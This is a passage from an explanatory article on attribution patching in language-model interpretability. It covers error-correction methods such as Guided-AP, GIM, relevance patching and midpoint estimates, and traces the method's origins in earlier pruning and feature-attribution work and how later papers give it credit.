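2. Divide them into eight equal groups and measure eight random neurons from each, 64 in all.
3. Find the median of the 64 errors.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that remains unmeasured.

Suppose five sampled neurons have true effects that exceed their estimates by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. Adding the median error, 0.03, to each estimate would correct a typical neuron well, but adding the mean, 0.124, would make four of the five estimates worse. The sample also has to be representative. When the team instead took the median from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of nine settings.

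On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons.

The team also compared it with other ways of using the budget on Gemma-2-9B, including AtP* as a guide to which neurons to check. Each cell shows the total error as a share of the total true effect, followed by the seconds per layer:

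| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP alone | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
| Check the largest AtP estimates | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| Check the largest AtP* estimates | 1.29%, 3.5 s | 1.72%, 2.7 s | 0.90%, 2.6 s |
| HVP on 256 neurons | 1.32%, 18.7 s | 1.76%, 18.7 s | 1.03%, 18.8 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
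| Patch every neuron | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

Guided-AP clearly reduced the total error, while AtP* barely changed it, as expected of a method meant to find a few badly missed neurons. Guided-AP adds the same number to thousands of unmeasured estimates, which reduces the total error but can't single out one such neuron. Both Guided-AP and the simple check also found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so Guided-AP improves the estimates of effect sizes rather than the search for important nodes. Plain AtP's error was below 2% on all three tasks, which is reassuring for anyone using it on neurons in a model of this size.

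A second version of Guided-AP uses the average error on 50 calibration prompts to correct a head's average effect on new ones. It relies on the error for a given head tending to be similar across prompts. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it raised the error by 52%. The team had mostly measured each head on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the errors there may not have been typical. Where the correction helped, the analysis had to cover roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to justify the extra work of calibration.

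### Changing the backward pass

Other methods alter the gradient itself. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through softmax and normalisation. Near-zero gradients arise when positions with similar values can compensate for one another. GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that represents this compensation, so that each position gets credit for the information it carries.

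GIM's scores therefore differ from the effect of a single patch, because the compensation does happen when a researcher patches the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found GIM significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when judged by single-head effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error for the top five heads rose from 18% to 55%. In the smaller test on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Edin and colleagues designed GIM to find faithful circuits, and these tests don't measure circuit faithfulness.

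Relevance patching, from Jafari and colleagues, freezes the normalisation denominators and attention weights, and also replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For GELU at an input of −1, the slope is −0.083 and the ratio is 0.159. If a patch moves the input from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00. The slope predicts a fall of 0.17, while the ratio predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign. This may partly explain why relevance patching did so much better than ordinary attribution patching on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. For small changes, however, the slope is always more accurate, so the method's success depends on patches being large enough to make the slope inaccurate.

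### Two robot models with opposite results

Attribution patching can work well in one model and fail in another on the same task. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by deleting it or changing "left" to "right", and patched the attention output of individual layers in the part of the model that generates movements.

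| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Attribution patching was an excellent substitute for activation patching on GR00T N1.7, but on π0.5 its estimates had no significant relationship with the true effects. The worst cases were instructions with a change of direction, where the estimated effects of four layers were between 0.0002 and 0.0013 while the true effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Excluding those instructions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, so they don't explain the whole failure.

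Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over later layers and that changes of direction may cross a threshold. The metric could also contribute, because it is the squared distance between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration, and its gradient is zero at a perfect match. Both models had trained on demonstrations for these tasks, and π0.5 reacted less to altered instructions, so its predictions may have stayed close enough to the minimum for the gradient to carry little information. KL divergence causes the same problem for EAP. The study doesn't test this explanation, but repeating the comparison with a metric that isn't at its minimum would be an easy way to check it.

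### Measuring the slope halfway

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) tested first-order estimates on patches that replace the whole residual stream at one position, where Nanda's estimates had been surprisingly poor. Attribution patching uses the slope at the starting activation, but Tanyel and Ayvaz used the slope at the midpoint between the two activations. For f(a) = a² and a move from 3 to 5, the slope at 4 is 8, so the estimated change is 8 × 2 = 16, which is exact. Using the midpoint cancels the curvature term for any function, without computing a Hessian.

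The midpoint estimate of the average effect was very close to the true value just before the final normalisation and the map to logits. The median error ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% across 13 models.

Running ordinary attribution patching in both directions and averaging the results gives some of this benefit. For the move between 3 and 5, the two estimates of 12 and 20 average to the true 16. For more complicated curves some error remains, and theory predicts that it will be about twice the midpoint's error, with the opposite sign. For example, when f(a) = a³ and a moves from 1 to 3, the true change is 26. The midpoint gives 24 and the two directions average 30, so the errors are −2 and +4. Tanyel and Ayvaz found opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and a median ratio of −0.52 between the midpoint's error and the average's error.

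Averaging both directions needs only one more backward pass, but the cancellation is exact only where the patched state determines the whole output. Earlier in the network, the output also depends on other positions, which differ between the clean and corrupted runs. The midpoint estimate there was still typically only 1% to 3% above the true average effect in six models of up to a billion parameters, and it was closer than the starting-point estimate at 79% to 86% of locations. But it needs a separate run for each location, because the model has to continue from a state halfway between the clean and corrupted ones. Activation patching also needs one run per location and is exact, so the midpoint is more useful for diagnosing errors than for replacing attribution patching.

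Gemma-2-9B was the main exception near the output. It caps its logits with a function that flattens out as they approach 30 or −30, which adds another place where saturation can occur. Removing this cap reduced the median error of the midpoint estimate from 6.1% to 3.3%, in line with the other large models.

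## Was the idea new, and how was the blog post credited?

Multiplying an activation by a gradient to predict the effect of changing the activation is decades older than attribution patching. Engineers used much the same shortcut for pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by removing parts it can do without. They had the same problem as Nanda, because testing the effect of removing each part takes one run per part. Kramár and colleagues cite some of this work, but Nanda doesn't mention it in the related-work section of his post.

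### Pruning with first-order estimates

An early version appears in *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988). They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid a separate run for every unit, they imagined a gate on each one, a number α that multiplies the unit's output and normally equals 1. The slope of the error with respect to α predicts what would happen if α fell to 0. By the chain rule, that slope is:

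slope for the gate = activation × slope for the activation

Mozer and Smolensky used the absolute error to compute relevance because the slope of a squared error approaches zero as the network's answers approach the right ones. The same problem later made KL divergence unusable with edge attribution patching.

Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2016) used the estimate in *PerforatedCNNs* to speed up image networks. Their method skips some positions in an image layer and fills the gaps with values from neighbouring positions. To choose which positions to skip, they estimated how much the loss would change if a value became zero, again by multiplying the value by its gradient.

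*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to the AtP* paper in both its formula and its experiments. Molchanov and colleagues pruned feature maps, each of which is the grid of outputs from one image filter. To get an exact ranking, which they called the oracle, they removed the maps one at a time and measured the change in loss. They then checked how well scores that took less computation reproduced that ranking. One of the networks, VGG-16, has 4,224 feature maps, so the exact ranking was slow but possible to compute. Kramár and colleagues later tested AtP on language models in much the same way.

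Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) brought the method to transformers in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They put a gate on each attention head and scored the head as:

head score = average over examples of |head output · gradient|

For comparison, the AtP score of a head output is:

AtP score = average over prompt pairs of |(corrupted output − clean output) · gradient|

If the corrupted output is zero, the two formulas are identical, including where they take the absolute value. Michel and colleagues took it before averaging so that large positive and negative contributions from different examples would not cancel. Kramár and colleagues give the same reason and credit the choice to Syed and colleagues, although it had already appeared in the pruning literature.

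Correcting such estimates for curvature also has an old precedent. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), LeCun, Denker and Solla scored a network's weights using the second-order term, half the curvature times the square of the weight. They dropped the first-order term because the slope of the loss is close to zero after training. *When Attribution Patching Lies* keeps both terms and applies them to activations instead of weights.

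Kramár and colleagues also list *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) as a similar formulation used for interpretability. It is a looser match because, as they note elsewhere in their paper, that method learns a mask over the nodes, which takes repeated training steps instead of a single gradient.

### What a second prompt changes

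Replacing zero with an activation from another prompt looks like a small edit to the formula, but it can reverse a ranking. Take two made-up components whose gradient is 2 in both cases:

| Component | Clean value | Corrupted value | Pruning score | Attribution patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects that the text is English | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Detects which name is repeated | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 4 |

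The pruning score measures what the network would lose without the component, which is what an engineer wants to know. A network that stopped recognising English would lose a lot. But a researcher studying how the model picks between "John" and "Mary" wants to leave out everything both prompts share, and the subtraction does that.

The shorter distance also makes the linear estimate more accurate. For the curve f(a) = a², moving from 3 to 0 changes the value by −9, while the slope at 3 predicts −18. Moving from 3 to 2.8 changes it by −1.16, while the slope predicts −1.2. Nanda's argument that patches are small local changes therefore does not apply to pruning, where removing a component may be a large change. The advantage depends on the prompts, because a corrupted activation can be further from the clean one than zero is.

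The post also contains the pruning formula, in the variant for attention weights that Nanda tried without a corrupted prompt. Michel and colleagues had already applied the same calculation to whole heads.

### Gradients as explanations

Nanda did connect the method to feature attribution, the branch of interpretability that assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. A simple version, gradient × input, multiplies each input value by the output's gradient with respect to that value. This is the pruning formula applied to pixels or word vectors.

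Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds a reference:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient between baseline and input

The baseline is usually something uninformative, such as a black image. Attribution patching has the same form, but it uses one gradient instead of an average, internal activations instead of inputs, and a second prompt as the baseline. Using one gradient is faster, but it loses a useful guarantee of integrated gradients, that the attributions of all the inputs add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs. In attribution patching, even the attributions of all the parts of one activation may not add up to the effect of patching it.

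Nanda called integrated gradients a personal favourite and noted that it is easy to apply to a model's internals. EAP-IG and the other averaging methods later used it this way.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which runs the network on a reference input and compares both the inputs and every neuron's activation with their values in that run. DeepLIFT was mainly meant to score inputs, but like attribution patching, it uses differences between two runs at every layer. It also handles saturation, which ordinary gradients can't. DeepLIFT's simplest rule replaces a function's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the earlier example of an attention weight that falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, the log-odds change by −10 and the weight by −0.880, so the ratio is 0.088,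 whereas the slope at the start is only 0.000335.

Shrikumar and colleagues presented saturation as a failure of gradient methods, so the general problem behind the QK fix was known, and a repair existed, seven years before the AtP* paper. The QK fix is more specific, and fast enough to run on every query and key. Jafari and colleagues draw on this older work more directly. They place DeepLIFT beside layer-wise relevance propagation, and relevance patching takes its replacement for gradients from the latter.

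The other predecessor Nanda names is *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), a study of image models. It applied attribution to hidden activations and estimated a neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Chris Olah, its first author, also suggested gradients to Nanda.

| Work | What it scores | Reference value | Gradient |
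|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky | Units | Zero | One point |
| Molchanov and colleagues | Feature maps | Zero | One point |
| Michel and colleagues | Attention heads | Zero | One point |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Inputs | Chosen baseline | Average along a path |
| Shrikumar and colleagues | Mainly inputs | Values from a reference run | Ratios of changes |
| Nanda | Any internal activation | Values from a contrasting prompt | One point |

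### How much novelty Nanda claimed

Nanda wrote "I introduce a technique called attribution patching" in the summary and labelled the relevant part as the post's main original contribution. The claim in the related-work section is narrower. Nanda knew of plenty of gradient-based attribution, but had not come across work focused on using it "to approximate the small, counterfactual changes of patching".

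The narrower claim holds up against the work above, none of which estimates the result of activation patching between two prompts that differ in one detail. Mozer, Molchanov and Michel estimate the effect of deletion. Sundararajan and Shrikumar aim to divide up an output fairly, and don't treat a measured intervention on each component as the right answer. Because attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, its estimates can be compared with exact values and its false negatives can be counted. Molchanov and colleagues could also compare their estimates with exact values, but for deletion.

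The omission of pruning still matters because pruning researchers had already compared first-order estimates with exact measurements on thousands of components. Those comparisons could have helped readers of the post judge how good the approximation is outside one small model, which is the question the post leaves most open.

### The work at Anthropic

Nanda's acknowledgements describe the work as an incomplete project from February and March 2022, when Nanda was on Anthropic's interpretability team. Nanda thanked three members of the team, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, and gave the warmest thanks to Olah for helping to spark the idea, suggesting gradient-based approximations and providing mentorship. Nanda also wrote in the opening lines that the team deserves a significant amount of the credit.

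By this account, Olah suggested the central step, using gradients. Nanda developed it, worked out where it should fail, and wrote the post and its notebook after leaving the company. The acknowledgements give no further detail about who did what. Citing the post as "Nanda" is correct, but readers will learn of Olah's role only if they follow the citation.

Nanda also wrote that Meng and colleagues' paper on causal tracing heavily inspired the project. The timing fits, since that paper first appeared in February 2022. Meng and colleagues patched windows of ten layers at a time. Nanda guessed that they needed such coarse patches because they measured raw probability, which can hide the effect of a single head.

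Arthur Conmy, who gave feedback on the post, was working on the ACDC circuit search at the time, and Nanda hoped attribution patching could help with it. Within the year, Conmy co-wrote the paper on edge attribution patching.

### 2022 or 2023?

Kramár and colleagues cite the post as "Nanda, 2022", while *When Attribution Patching Lies* lists the same title and URL under 2023. The post came out in 2023 and describes research done in 2022.

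The post must date from after the project, because Nanda had already left Anthropic when he wrote it. He also discusses the paper by Wang and colleagues on indirect object identification, from November 2022, and causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published that December. He suggests following up a hackathon project from early 2023 that found a neuron in GPT-2 Large for choosing between "a" and "an". The host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Nanda as an independent researcher who had formerly worked with Olah at Anthropic, in an interview released on 4 February.

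On 4 June 2023, Nanda published *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023) on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and described it as an excerpt from the attribution patching post. The full post had therefore appeared by then, in the first half of 2023, about a year after the experiments.

Misdating the blog post to 2022 is harmless for most purposes, but it makes edge attribution patching look like a follow-up from the next year, when both appeared in 2023.

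### How the AtP* paper gives credit

The AtP* paper cites Nanda at the first mention of attribution patching in both its abstract and its introduction. Its list of contributions covers the study of the method's failures, the two corrections, the comparison with other methods and the statistical check, but not attribution patching itself.

Kramár and colleagues cite Figurnov, Molchanov and Nanda together for the Taylor expansion. In their related-work section, they also cite Michel and De Cao and say that they use the version "as formulated in Nanda (2022)". These citations are fairer to the pruning literature than the post was, and Nanda, as a co-author, helped make the correction. The credit to Nanda is accurate even though the post's main formula is for denoising and theirs is for noising, because Nanda had written that the method works exactly the same way in both directions.

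They also credit the post for several smaller points, including its extension of attribution patching to edges, its doubts about whole layers and residual streams, and its proposal to freeze the denominators in layer normalisation.

Kramár and colleagues credit the post less where they describe the two failures. They don't cite it for the warning about saturated attention, the link between softmax and the sigmoid, or GradDrop's basic operation, although Nanda had described all three. They added a great deal to these ideas, but someone who read only the paper would think that Nanda had proposed a formula and that others had done all the thinking about saturation.

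This is less serious because Nanda, the source of the method, was also an adviser on the paper. The paper's statement of contributions lists János Kramár as research lead, Tom Lieberum as a core contributor, and Rohin Shah and Nanda as advisers who gave feedback and guidance. All four were at Google DeepMind. But the paper has no acknowledgements section and doesn't thank Olah, Olsson, Elhage or Hume at Anthropic for their part in the original project. This is normal, since papers seldom repeat the acknowledgements of the works they cite, but it means that only the post records the Anthropic team's role.

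Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues also left the citation "(Nanda, 2022)" out of the abstract when they announced the paper on the Alignment Forum. The rest of the abstract is nearly the same. Abstracts posted without a reference list often omit citations, and the announcement does name Nanda as an author.

The abstract on DeepMind's own publication page is more likely to mislead. In it, Kramár and colleagues "propose to use Attribution Patching (AtP)" as a first filter before activation patching. They propose only this use of the method, but because the abstract gives no citation, a reader could easily think they invented the whole method. The blog post had also already described using it as a filter.

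### The name and the place of publication

Nanda's name for the method, "attribution patching", remained in use even though it differs from "activation patching" by only a few letters and has the same initials. Nanda warned readers about the similarity twice in the first few paragraphs of the post. The abbreviation AtP avoids the shared initials, and Kramár and colleagues called their corrected version AtP*.

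The abbreviation AtP is now also used for the original method. For example, Jafari and colleagues, including Nanda, call plain attribution patching AtP and the more reliable version AtP*. On DeepMind's page, formatting has removed two asterisks from the abstract, so it reads "a variant of AtP called AtP".

DeepMind's page for the AtP* paper dates it to 4 March 2024 and lists its venue as arXiv, which hosts papers without peer review. The title on that page has "efficient and scalable methods" where the paper has "an efficient and scalable method". *When Attribution Patching Lies*, published more than two years later, lists conferences for the IOI and ACDC papers in its references but only a year for AtP*. Neither the first blog post nor the AtP* paper seems to have been published in a journal or at a conference, though the edge attribution patching paper appeared in the BlackboxNLP workshop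 proceedings.

That may partly explain how people cite them. The gradient estimate came from the post, but anyone who wants a formally published source for it has to cite the edge paper or something later.

### How later papers divide the credit

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* divides the credit most clearly. Zhang and colleagues credit Nanda with the linear approximation and Kramár and colleagues with repairs for specific failures. They then list relevance patching, GIM, integrated gradients and second-order correction as other ways to improve the estimates. This matches what each work contributed, except that it omits the pruning papers.

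*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also credits the method to Nanda. It cites the AtP* paper for a narrower point, that activation patching takes too much compute when a model has many components. Its experiments use EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' method, which builds on the basic idea in Nanda's post. They don't use either of the AtP* corrections.

Work on circuits sometimes doesn't mention the post. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues describe activation patching and then introduce edge attribution patching as the method that approximates it with a first-order Taylor expansion, without mentioning Nanda or AtP*. Their account of saturation likewise mentions EAP-IG but not the QK fix. This selection is sensible for a paper that compares circuit-finding methods, because AtP* was never tested as one. But it credits the edge attribution patching paper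 with an approximation and an edge formula that were already in the post.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, gives attribution patching its own entry. The entry credits Syed and colleagues with extending the method to edges and Hanna and colleagues with adding integrated gradients, but does not discuss saturation, cancellation or AtP*. According to the entry, attribution patching can find a circuit in two forward passes and one backward pass, but those passes only produce scores. Finding a circuit also requires choosing a cut-off and testing whether the chosen parts together reproduce the behaviour. The survey also omits Nanda's warning that the method is for generating hypotheses.

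Citations in these papers differ consistently by subject. Papers about the accuracy of estimates cite Nanda for the method and Kramár and colleagues for its failures, whereas papers about circuits are more likely to start from edge attribution patching. There are too few papers here to tell how often each work gets the credit.

### The complaint about reinvention

Critics have accused safety-minded interpretability researchers of neglecting older work in general. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of forum posts, Stephen Casper argued that the community was too insular and had reinvented or renamed ideas that other fields already studied. For example, Casper linked superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, to earlier research on disentangling the factors that a network represents.

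Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) traced the history of the same divide in *Mechanistic?*. They distinguished four uses of the word "mechanistic", some technical and some cultural, and argued that the ambiguity arose because a new community grew up in parallel with natural language processing researchers who had long studied the internals of language models. Both critiques are about the field as a whole rather than attribution patching in particular.

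The history of attribution patching partly fits the complaint. A first-order estimate from pruning reappeared under a new name in a blog post that didn't mention pruning. Because the name doesn't indicate the connection, someone searching for "attribution patching" would not find three decades of work with activation × gradient.

The charge of insularity is weaker. Nanda traced activation patching to Vig and colleagues, who worked in natural language processing, and through them to Judea Pearl's research on causality. The post also cites integrated gradients, and Nanda described its list of related work as brief and incomplete. A new name was also reasonable, because "Taylor pruning" would be misleading for a method that removes nothing and compares two prompts.

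The AtP* paper then added much of the missing background, citing work on pruning, causal mediation analysis from the 1990s onwards, and the separate literature on causal abstraction. Its tests compare AtP with ways of patching nodes in groups, but not with integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, two older methods designed to handle saturated functions. Later studies have tested integrated gradients against plain attribution patching, but comparing DeepLIFT's rule directly with the QK fix on the same queries and keys would show whether the older rule was already good enough.
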